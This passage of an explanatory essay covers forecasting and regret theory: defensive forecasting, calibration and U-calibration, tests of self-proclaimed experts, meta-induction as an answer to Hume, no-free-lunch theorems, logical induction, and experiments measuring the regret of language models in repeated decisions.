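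3. For a fixed number of days, this is a finite zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, some randomised strategy does equally well without knowing the plan.

The proof doesn't say what the strategy is. Perdomo and Recht describe a concrete method, *defensive forecasting*, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. It chooses each forecast to offset past errors. Suppose the forecaster only wants the average forecast to match the share of rainy days. Let $S$ be the number of rainy days so far minus the sum of the forecasts. The forecaster announces 100 per cent if $S$ is positive and 0 per cent otherwise. If $y$ is the next outcome and $p$ the forecast, then

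$$(S + y - p)^2 = S^2 + 2S(y-p) + (y-p)^2.$$

The middle term is never positive, whatever the weather does, so $S^2$ grows by at most 1 a day and $S$ is at most $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ days. (In fact $S$ never exceeds 1, because this rule simply repeats the previous day's weather.)

For calibration, the forecaster calculates a similar sum $S(p)$ for each possible forecast $p$, giving more weight to errors on days when the forecast was close to $p$. It then looks for a $p$ where the sum is zero, and rounds that $p$ at random to a nearby point on a grid. With steps of 5 points, for example, 89 per cent becomes 90 four times out of five and 85 otherwise. With a suitable grid, the error at each forecast value is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the weather.

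### When rain and sun alternate

Suppose it rains every other day. The table compares four ways of forecasting this sequence, with all figures per day.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100% before rain, 0% before sun | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 90% before rain, 10% before sun | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.24 |
| Repeat yesterday's weather | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

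The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated and has no regret against other constant forecasts, but it misses an obvious pattern, as the coin-tosser does in Recht's game with alternating colours. The 90/10 forecast is much more useful, but its calibration error is worse. The defensive rule in the last row matches the average, as intended, but is wrong every day.

The Brier score ranks these forecasts more sensibly. It is the sum of a calibration score, which here uses squared errors, and a *refinement score*, which is low if the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. The forecaster whom the farmer trusted has a daily score of 0.20, of which 0.04 is calibration and 0.16 is refinement. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, argue for judging expertise by the whole Brier score, because anyone can make the calibration part small. They also show how to correct any forecaster's calibration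 as the forecasts come in, without losing refinement.

But a Brier score is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 0.25 is the best possible for fair coin tosses and poor for alternating weather. Foster and Vohra's survey makes the same point about the logarithmic scoring rule, which a tester could use to certify a single forecaster only by knowing in advance how unpredictable the outcomes are.

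Another remedy is to require calibration on particular groups of days. When rainy and dry days alternate, the constant forecast fails if the tester checks days after rain separately from days after dry weather. If two dry days always follow two rainy ones, it passes that check and fails only when the tester groups days by the weather on the previous two. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that some forecaster can pass any countable list of such checks, including every check a computer could carry out. A forecaster that passes them all must eventually learn the alternation.

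For regret, the remedy is again a longer list of experts, as in Recht's game. Perdomo and Recht prove that under the Brier score, a defensive forecaster's total regret against the best of $N$ experts is at most $(\ln N)/2$, or about 3.5 with 1,000 experts, however long the game lasts. Someone still has to put a suitable expert on the list, but if one of the 1,000 always predicts the opposite of yesterday's weather, the forecaster's total score on the alternating sequence is at most about 4.5, while the constant forecast's score grows by 25 every 100 days.

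### Can someone who knows nothing pass the test?

A client may want to know whether a forecaster has any expertise before paying for it. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, imagine a tester, Alice, and a self-proclaimed expert, Bob. Alice's test uses only the outcomes so far and the forecasts Bob has actually made. If Bob announces the true probabilities, the test rejects him with probability at most $\varepsilon$, whatever those probabilities are.

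They prove that if Bob knows the test, he can pass it with probability as close to $1-\varepsilon$ as he likes on every sequence, even if he knows nothing about the weather. Sandroni had proved this in 2003 for tests that end after a fixed number of rounds. The argument resembles the one for calibration. If Bob knew Nature's plan, he could announce the true probabilities and would probably pass. By a minimax theorem, he therefore has a randomised strategy that works without knowing the plan. Shmaya extended the result to essentially any test based on forecasts and outcomes, so even infinite data doesn't help Alice.

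Some tests are especially easy to cheat. Perdomo and Recht consider a forecaster who must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature is lower on 90 per cent of days. The forecaster can pass without looking at a thermometer, by naming an absurdly high temperature on nine days and an absurdly low one on the tenth.

A financial penalty doesn't deter Bob either. Suppose he receives a fee for forecasting but loses 100 if the test rejects him, and the test rejects a true expert at most 5 per cent of the time. A fee of 5 is then enough to attract a true expert. At any higher fee, Bob can also expect to make a profit despite his ignorance, because he can keep his chance of rejection close enough to 5 per cent.

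If the game is long enough, requiring low regret against a fixed list of experts is a test of this kind, because someone who announces the true probabilities will probably have low regret. Bob can also pass it by running a no-regret algorithm.

The impossibility result depends on its assumptions, and Alice can sometimes do better:

- **She can demand a complete theory at the start.** Bob then has to say what he would forecast after every possible history, including those that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of such theories that an ignorant expert can't reliably pass. It may take a very long time, however. Sandroni and Olszewski, in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, show that if any theory is allowed, Bob can avoid exposure for any number of periods fixed in advance.
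- **She can restrict the theories.** Bob can still pass if the daily chance of rain must lie between 20 and 80 per cent, but the result no longer holds if it must lie outside the range from 40 to 60. Nature could toss a coin to choose between a 20 and an 80 per cent chance, which makes the overall chance 50 per cent, a forecast Bob isn't allowed to make.
- **She can exploit limits on computing power.** Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that Bob can pass only if he can factor large numbers, a problem with no known fast solution.
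- **She can compare several experts.** If one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a suitable test can identify that expert. But if neither does, both can produce false forecasts that pass.

Bob also needs to know which test Alice will use, or at least the probability that she will choose each one, because no single strategy passes every possible test.

These results matter a lot to someone paying for expertise. The farmer has less reason to care whether Bob knows anything, as long as Bob's forecasts lead to good decisions.

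### Low regret for every user

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose a measure that depends on users' losses but doesn't require the forecaster to know them. The *U-calibration error* is the largest regret under any proper scoring rule $\ell$ with values between −1 and 1:

$$\text{UCal} = \max_{\ell}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(p_t,y_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(\beta,y_t)\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the forecast, $y_t$ the outcome and $\beta$ the base rate. A user's loss from following a forecast is itself a proper scoring rule, so keeping this error low keeps regret low for every user with payoffs in that range. Up to a factor of 2, it is enough to check users who choose between two actions at some threshold, as the photographer and the farmer do.

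Calibrated forecasts have low U-calibration error, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose it rains on half the days and the forecast is always 50 per cent. If each forecast is shifted by a different tiny amount, upwards on rainy days and downwards on dry ones, no user does any worse. But no forecast occurs twice any more, so the calibration error rises from zero to about half the number of days.

Forecasts that are far from calibrated can also have low U-calibration error. Suppose 500 rainy days come before 500 dry ones, and the forecaster always announces the share of rainy days so far. The calibration error is about 347. Someone who can pay 0.7 for cover against a rain loss of 1 would buy it until about day 714, when the forecast drops below 70 per cent, and lose 500 in total. If the forecast were always the base rate of 50 per cent, the same person would never buy cover and would lose 500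 on the rainy days. The two losses are also about equal at every other price of cover.

No user has any regret, even though the forecaster still announces at least 50 per cent after hundreds of dry days in a row. Hedge was just as slow to adapt in the earlier game where the better action changed halfway.

Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm draws each forecast at random so that every user with a threshold acts as if they were running Hedge on their own losses. If $\bar{y}$ is the share of rainy days in the first $t-1$ days, the forecast for day $t$ is at most $v$ with probability

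$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(t-1)(v-\bar{y})/\sqrt{T}}}$$

for any $v$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1. In a game of 10,000 days with rain on 300 of the first 1,000, the next forecast is between 10 and 50 per cent about 96 per cent of the time. The farmer leaves the crop uncovered with a probability of about 2 per cent, just as Hedge would with the farmer's losses.

The expected U-calibration error over $T$ days is of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million days, ignoring constants here and below. Kleinberg and colleagues report that the best calibration algorithms then known had a calibration error of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000, and that no algorithm can get below order $T^{0.528}$, or about 1,500.

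However, U-calibration doesn't limit swap regret, and Kleinberg and colleagues prove that badly miscalibrated forecasts always leave some possible user with high swap regret. They think limiting swap regret matters when the forecast is about another player who might exploit the user, but they see no obvious benefit when it is about the weather.

Newer work makes the choice less important. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) reports that, for two outcomes, Hu and Wu found a forecaster in 2024 that gives every user swap regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with the lower bound for calibration, because the calibration error adds up the errors at different forecast values, while those errors may hurt different users. Checking the guarantee from data is harder. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes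 that estimating the largest swap regret takes many observations, and that a tiny change in the forecasts can change it abruptly.

Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, found another weakness in the earlier algorithms. In a game of 10,000 days without rain, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm announces a 100 per cent chance of rain with probability at least 12 per cent on each of days 2 to 101. Its expected Brier regret is therefore at least 12, whereas announcing the share of rainy days so far would incur a total loss of at most 1, all on the first day. Frongillo and colleagues designed a forecaster whose regret over $T$ days grows only logarithmically for smooth scoring rules such as the Brier score, and roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ for all others.

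*Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (Dewasurendra, 2026) achieves the best possible rates for both with a simpler method. Each day, the forecaster gives every past day a fresh random weight and announces the weighted share of rainy days. Over 10,000 days, the expected regret is at most about 25 under the Brier score and at most 566 for any user with payoffs between −1 and 1. The guarantee applies to each user separately, averaged over the forecaster's random draws, so it doesn't limit the regret of whichever user ends up with the most.

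## Does low regret show that something has been learned?

Bob, the forecaster who knew nothing about the weather, could pass a regret test by running a no-regret algorithm. One could reply that after a few thousand days he would no longer be ignorant, because he would have learned from the algorithm which experts to trust. Whether that is right depends on how good the experts are, and on whether the low regret is guaranteed or was only observed in one run.

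Low regret in a single run is weak evidence of learning. A driver who takes the bridge every morning out of habit has no regret if the bridge happens to be the better route, but has learned nothing.

A guarantee of low regret on every sequence is stronger evidence of learning than low regret on one sequence, because only an algorithm that responds to its feedback can meet it. Suppose a learner ignores its feedback and in round $t$ takes action A with a probability $p_t$ fixed in advance, and B otherwise. If A loses 1 in every round and B loses 0, the learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is $\sum p_t$. If the losses are swapped, it is $T - \sum p_t$. These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. The better action loses nothing in either case, so the learner has linear regret on at least one of the two sequences.

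The learner can only pick up differences between the experts this way. If every expert is wrong on half the days, the learner can also be wrong on half the days and still have low regret.

Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, accepts this limit and still considers regret bounds remarkable, because they need no model of the world. His example is a bettor who knows nothing about horses but sees other people's bets before each race. After a fairly small number of races, the bettor can do almost as well as the best of those people, even if there are a billion of them and their results are related in complicated ways.

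Suppose there are 1,000 races with two horses each, and a wrong pick loses 1. Hedge's regret bound against a billion experts is then about 102 wrong picks. If the best expert picks 800 winners, the learner can expect at least 698. But if all billion are guessing, the luckiest will still pick about 595, and the bound guarantees the learner only 493 on average, fewer than the 500 it would expect from tossing a coin. With a billion experts, neither the best expert's 595 winners nor the learner's low regret is evidence that anyone can predict the races.

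In Steinhardt's account, the regret guarantee is that if at least one model in the class has a small error, the learner's error will be at most slightly larger. The Bayesian guarantee is that no other method will do better if the data really came from the prior. Steinhardt prefers the regret guarantee because its assumption is easier to understand and more often true. But the contrast is limited, since Steinhardt also notes that under the logarithmic scoring rule the strategy with the regret guarantee is Bayesian updating.

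People often also want to learn a rule that will work on new data, and a regret bound doesn't provide that without some assumption about the source of the data. Assuming independent draws from one distribution is enough, as online-to-batch conversion shows. Cosma Shalizi's annotated reading list *Low-Regret Learning* (2012) cites a result by Agarwal and Duchi that allows the data to be dependent, as long as the dependence fades quickly enough over time.

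### Using regret to justify induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz puts regret bounds to their most ambitious use, as an answer to David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that nobody can justify expecting the future to resemble the past by pointing out that this has worked so far, because that argument already relies on induction. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, restates a solution in two steps. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

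1. A person who has to make predictions has a limited number of methods to draw on, and can see what each method predicts and how well it has done.
2. *Meta-induction* predicts a weighted average of these methods' predictions, with weights that depend on past success.
3. On every possible sequence of events, the long-run success rate of meta-induction is at least as high as that of the best accessible method.
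4. Meta-induction is therefore a reasonable policy whatever the future is like.
5. So far, inductive methods such as those of science have predicted better than the accessible alternatives, such as guessing and claimed clairvoyance.
6. Meta-induction therefore recommends relying on inductive methods now.

Premise 3 is a theorem about Hedge with a learning rate that falls over time, and it applies to losses under which averaging predictions does no harm. With $m$ methods, meta-induction's success rate after $n$ predictions is at most $1.77\sqrt{(\ln m)/n}$ below the best method's. For ten methods and 10,000 predictions, the gap is at most 2.7 percentage points. Premise 5 is empirical, but Schurz argues that using it isn't circular, because the case for following the track record rests on mathematics, not on past success.

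The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had tried something similar in the 1940s, arguing that induction will succeed if any method does. The weak point was that a clairvoyant might do better than induction. Meta-induction can handle this possibility because it would give most of the weight to a clairvoyant with a good record.

The conclusion is only that meta-induction is optimal among the accessible methods, and an optimal method can still be unreliable. In a world where nothing can be predicted, every method fails, and meta-induction merely does no worse than the others. Schurz accepts this, since no argument that assumes nothing about the future could rule out such a world.

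### Which methods are in the pool?

Arnold (2010), in *Can the Best-Alternative Justification Solve Hume's Problem?*, objects that the argument fails if there are infinitely many competing predictors. For example, a pool with a method for every possible sequence is no easier to match than the free clairvoyant in the bit-guessing game.

Sterkenburg (2019) raises a related difficulty in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*. The pool of prediction methods keeps growing as people invent new ones, so a guarantee that covers only the current pool is not enough.

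*Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022), Schurz's reply to both, extends the theorem to pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. This condition makes sense because the bound depends on $(\ln m)/n$, where $m$ is the number of methods and $n$ is the number of rounds. The ratio shrinks to zero if $m$ grows like $n^2$, but stays at about 0.69 if $m$ doubles every round. The reply also covers some infinite pools. It treats methods that make the same predictions as equivalent, and requires the number of equivalence classes to grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

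Another way to handle an infinite list is to start with unequal weights, for example by giving method number $k$ a share $1/(k(k+1))$ of the total, so that the shares add up to 1. With the learning rate used earlier for 10,000 rounds, Hedge's allowance is about 376 against the thousandth method and about 1,020 against the billionth. If the learning rate falls suitably over time, the gap per round between Hedge and any particular method shrinks to zero. This doesn't contradict Arnold, because no single allowance covers the whole list, and a method far enough down can stay ahead of Hedge for as long as one likes.

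Someone has to order the list, though, and past data don't determine how. Steinhardt points out that every hypothesis has an alternative that agrees with it up to now and predicts the opposite from then on. Both have the same record, so a learner can treat them differently today only because of their starting places in the list. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous, and Schurz's reply also discusses it. The regret theorem offers some protection, because a method that starts to fail tomorrow will lose its weight. But the theorem doesn't show that the rule "rain every other day" deserves more trust tonight than "rain every other day until tonight, then never again".

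Others doubt that a justification of meta-induction carries over to ordinary induction. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, examines this step and finds it inadequate. Sterkenburg objects in a separate paper that the argument justifies following science only for now, since something else might have the better record tomorrow. A person may therefore be entitled to predict that the next piece of copper will conduct electricity, but not to conclude that all copper does. Schurz (2024) responds with a version of meta-induction meant to justify generalisations too.

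The objections mostly limit what premise 3 implies about learning, without refuting the premise. Someone with a good pool of methods can still expect to find out which one works.

### If all algorithms are equal on average

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which seem to imply that no algorithm learns better than any other. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 deterministic ways of predicting from the past. Each of the 128 is right every day in one history, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three, and wrong every day in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average.

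This is compatible with the regret theorems, which do favour some algorithms over others, because the two concern different quantities, as one can check on the same eight histories. The table gives regret against the better of "always tasty" and "never tasty". The last row is the learner that Rakhlin's construction gave for three rounds of guessing bits.

| Method | Average mistakes | Average regret | Largest regret |
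|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict tasty | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Tasty on day 1, then the opposite of yesterday | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Tasty on day 1, then the same as yesterday | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Rakhlin's learner | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

No-free-lunch equalises the averages. Regret theorems concern the worst case, and there the methods differ a lot.

The same holds in longer games. Over 100 days, Hedge makes at most about 6 more mistakes in expectation than "always tasty" on any history, and at least 94 fewer if no breakfast is tasty. Both still average 50 mistakes over all histories, because the many histories on which Hedge does slightly worse balance the few on which it does far better. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, agrees that this is possible. The no-free-lunch theorems compare algorithms in isolation,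 whereas meta-induction exploits correlations between its own errors and those of the methods it follows. Wolpert calls this one free lunch among several.

The disagreement is about what the averages mean. Treating all histories as equally likely means assuming that each breakfast is a fair coin toss, whatever happened before. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, say this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that no algorithm learns. Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, resolves the apparent conflict in a similar way. In the long run, coin-toss sequences almost certainly leave every method with the same success rate. The assumption therefore gives a total probability of zero to the worlds in which meta-induction has a lasting advantage, although there are infinitely many of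 them.

Wolpert replies that the theorems don't assume the world is uniformly random. The average is a mathematical tool, and averaging over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to histories gives the same result. He adds that someone who says only that the real world isn't uniformly random, without saying how it differs, has given no reason to prefer one algorithm over another. Schurz answers, as do Sterkenburg and Grünwald, that averaging over probability assignments just applies the uniform assumption to the assignments instead of the histories. Their argument is stronger. Wolpert is right that a critic who wants to make a claim about average performance has to defend some probabilities, but a regret bound isn't a claim about average performance.

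Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker result that needs no averaging. For any algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm is therefore biased towards some kinds of world. They argue that we should see standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model chosen by the user, and that we can only expect an algorithm to do as well as possible relative to that model. They don't discuss Hedge in these terms, but it fits the description, with the list of experts as the model. On this view, low regret shows that the algorithm did well relative to the experts it was given, and the choice of experts needs a separate, local defence.

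Wolpert also thinks that the guarantees say little about real science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch. The small number of theories does make the benchmark weaker. Infrequent switching is less of a problem, because learners with full information can keep their regret at order $\sqrt{T}$ while rarely changing their minds. (Wolpert's own example of a good strategy, following whichever option has the best record so far, is the rule that fails on alternating losses.)

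### Prices that no trader can beat

If low regret depends so heavily on the list, one response is to make the list include every pattern that a computer could feasibly find. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) do something like this in *Logical Induction*. They want to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, such as a claim about a remote digit of π.

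"Logical Induction" describes a learner that sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement every day. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A separate process slowly proves theorems. A trader is any efficient program that buys and sells shares at each day's prices. It *exploits* the learner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, where a gain or loss is possible if it is consistent with the theorems proved so far. The learner satisfies the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it.

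A safe price is easy to find when there is one trader and one statement. Let $d(p)$ be the number of shares the trader wants at price $p$, negative if it wants to sell, and suppose $d$ is continuous. The trader's profit is the payout, which is $d(p)$ if the statement is true and 0 otherwise, minus the cost $p\,d(p)$.

1. If the trader still wants to buy at a price of 1, the learner charges 1, and the trader can't gain.
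2. If it still wants to sell at a price of 0, the learner charges 0, and again it can't gain.
3. Otherwise the trader buys at 0 and sells at 1, so at some price in between it wants no shares at all. A trader that wants $3 - 5p$ shares, for example, leaves the market at 0.6.

The full algorithm limits each trader's budget, combines the traders into one, and finds prices for all statements at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. This is similar to defensive forecasting.

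A forecaster who always says 50 per cent when rain and sun alternate fails this criterion, because a trader that buys one share before each rainy day gains 0.5 every time, and its total profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices meeting the criterion converge to coherent probabilities, and that the learner comes to trust provable statements of any easily generated kind, often long before their proofs are found. If no efficient program can predict certain digits of π better than chance, the learner ends up giving each possible value a probability of 10 per cent.

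The criterion is less different from regret than the talk of trading suggests. Suppose that every share pays out the next day, and that a trader with its own probabilities $q_t$ divides all its money between the two outcomes in proportion to them. If $q_t(y_t)$ and $p_t(y_t)$ are the trader's and the learner's probabilities for what actually happened, the trader's wealth grows from 1 to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{q_t(y_t)}{p_t(y_t)}.$$

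The logarithm of this product is the learner's regret against the trader under the logarithmic scoring rule. If the learner always gives rain a 50 per cent chance, a trader that gives it 90 per cent before rainy days and 10 per cent before sunny ones multiplies its money by 1.8 a day and has 357 times its stake after ten days. Such traders are all unable to win without limit exactly when the learner's regret against each of them stays below some constant.

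The main difference is that Hedge's bound gives a figure after 10,000 rounds, while the logical induction criterion gives none after any number of rounds. The constant that limits a trader's winnings can be arbitrarily large, so a trader may win a million before the learner adapts. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run. The criterion is a good account of what an ideal learner would eventually notice, but an engineer can't use it to compare how much two programs have learned by a given date.

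### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) extend this approach from prices to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent faces one decision after another and sees only the reward of the option it takes. A *hypothesis* is an efficient program that recommends an option each time and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also states how much it expects to earn. Roughly, it counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

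- In the long run, it doesn't earn less on average than it said it would.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice. The agent may reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Such an agent can't ignore a good option for ever. If some efficient program can identify an option that always gives a reward of at least 0.7, the agent's average reward will be at least 0.7 in the long run.

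The case against regret comes from problems in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 1/3, and option B gives 1 if a perfect predictor has predicted that the agent will take A, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always takes A earns 1/3 per round, the most any predictable agent can earn. Yet its regret is 2/3 per round, because B would have given 1 each time if the prediction had stayed the same. An agent that always takes B earns nothing but has a regret of only 1/3 per round. The lowest regret a predictable agent can achieve is 2/9 per round, by taking A a third of the time, which earns it an average of 1/9.

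In this problem, regret counts the loss of a reward that nobody could collect. When the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues tests the hypothesis that B gives a large reward, it gets nothing and goes back to A. Randomising in secret would restore the usual regret bounds, so the objection applies only to deterministic programs and to environments that can read the program's random numbers.

Like logical induction, this criterion has the weakness that it sets no deadline. The agent has to test each persistent hypothesis infinitely often, but the tests can become as rare as one in a million rounds. The agent also learns only from tests, so it is no safer than other learners where one test can be fatal.

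### Finitely many mistakes

A learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ can still make infinitely many mistakes, which was also a problem for control engineers. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (Lu, 2024) studies a stricter goal, in which the learner makes only finitely many mistakes in an endless sequence if the truth is in its class of hypotheses.

For a numbered list of hypotheses, this is possible even if the list is infinite. The learner follows the majority of the hypotheses with a clean record, as it could when one of $K$ experts was perfect, but the vote of hypothesis $k$ now has weight $1/(k(k+1))$. Each mistake removes at least half the remaining weight, and the true hypothesis keeps its own, so the number of mistakes $M$ satisfies

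$$2^{-M} \ge \frac{1}{k(k+1)}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad M \le \log_2\big(k(k+1)\big).$$

The learner makes at most 19 mistakes if hypothesis 1,000 is true, and at most 39 if hypothesis 1,000,000 is true. The bound depends on which hypothesis is true but not on the order of the observations. Lu calls learning with such a bound *non-uniform*.

Often no single bound holds for all hypotheses. Suppose the learner knows only that there will be finitely many rainy days. If it always predicts dry weather, it will be wrong only finitely many times. But for any learner and any number $N$, there is a sequence of weather that makes the learner wrong on each of the first $N$ days and is dry after that.

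Lu proves that finitely many mistakes are possible exactly when the hypothesis class is a countable union of smaller classes, each with a single mistake bound of its own. Some uncountable classes meet this condition. Even if no hypothesis in the class is perfect, a class that meets it allows regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with a bound that depends on the hypothesis used for comparison.

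Making only finitely many mistakes is the criterion here that comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by having learned something, because from some day on the learner is always right. But nobody can tell when that day has come. The learner in the example may see a thousand dry days in a row and still have a rainy day ahead. The criterion also requires the class to contain a true hypothesis, which is the assumption that regret was designed to avoid.

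### Measuring the regret of language models

Researchers have also used regret to test whether language models can make decisions. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) had several models, including GPT-4, make repeated decisions with full information and play repeated games. In most cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, and models that played each other tended towards equilibrium. But GPT-4 failed on some simple sequences of losses.

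Park and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the successes. If the people who produced the training data chose in a certain noisy but sensible way, a model trained to imitate them would behave like the algorithm that adds random noise to each action's total and picks the action with the best result. They also propose training models to reduce regret, which doesn't require labels for the right actions. They prove that such training can lead to a known no-regret algorithm in a very small model of the same general type, and in their experiments it helped with the cases that had gone wrong.

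Bandit feedback was harder for models of that period. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple slot-machine problems. The only set-up that explored well enough was GPT-4 reasoning step by step, with a summary of past results instead of the raw history. These tests are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

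Regret scores can show that a model isn't using its feedback properly, for example when its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds on an easy sequence. Low scores are harder to interpret, because "no-regret" is a claim about every sequence and a test covers only a few, for a limited number of rounds. Park and colleagues therefore decline to say whether the models are no-regret learners. A model that always gives the same answer to the same history isn't one, because an adversary could predict its answers.

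A model can also have low regret without learning anything during the test. It may favour the better action because of its name, or because it recognises the problem from its training data. A researcher could check for this by swapping the losses of the two actions and running the test again. A model that learned from the feedback would switch to the other action, while one that relied on the name would keep its choice and its regret would rise.
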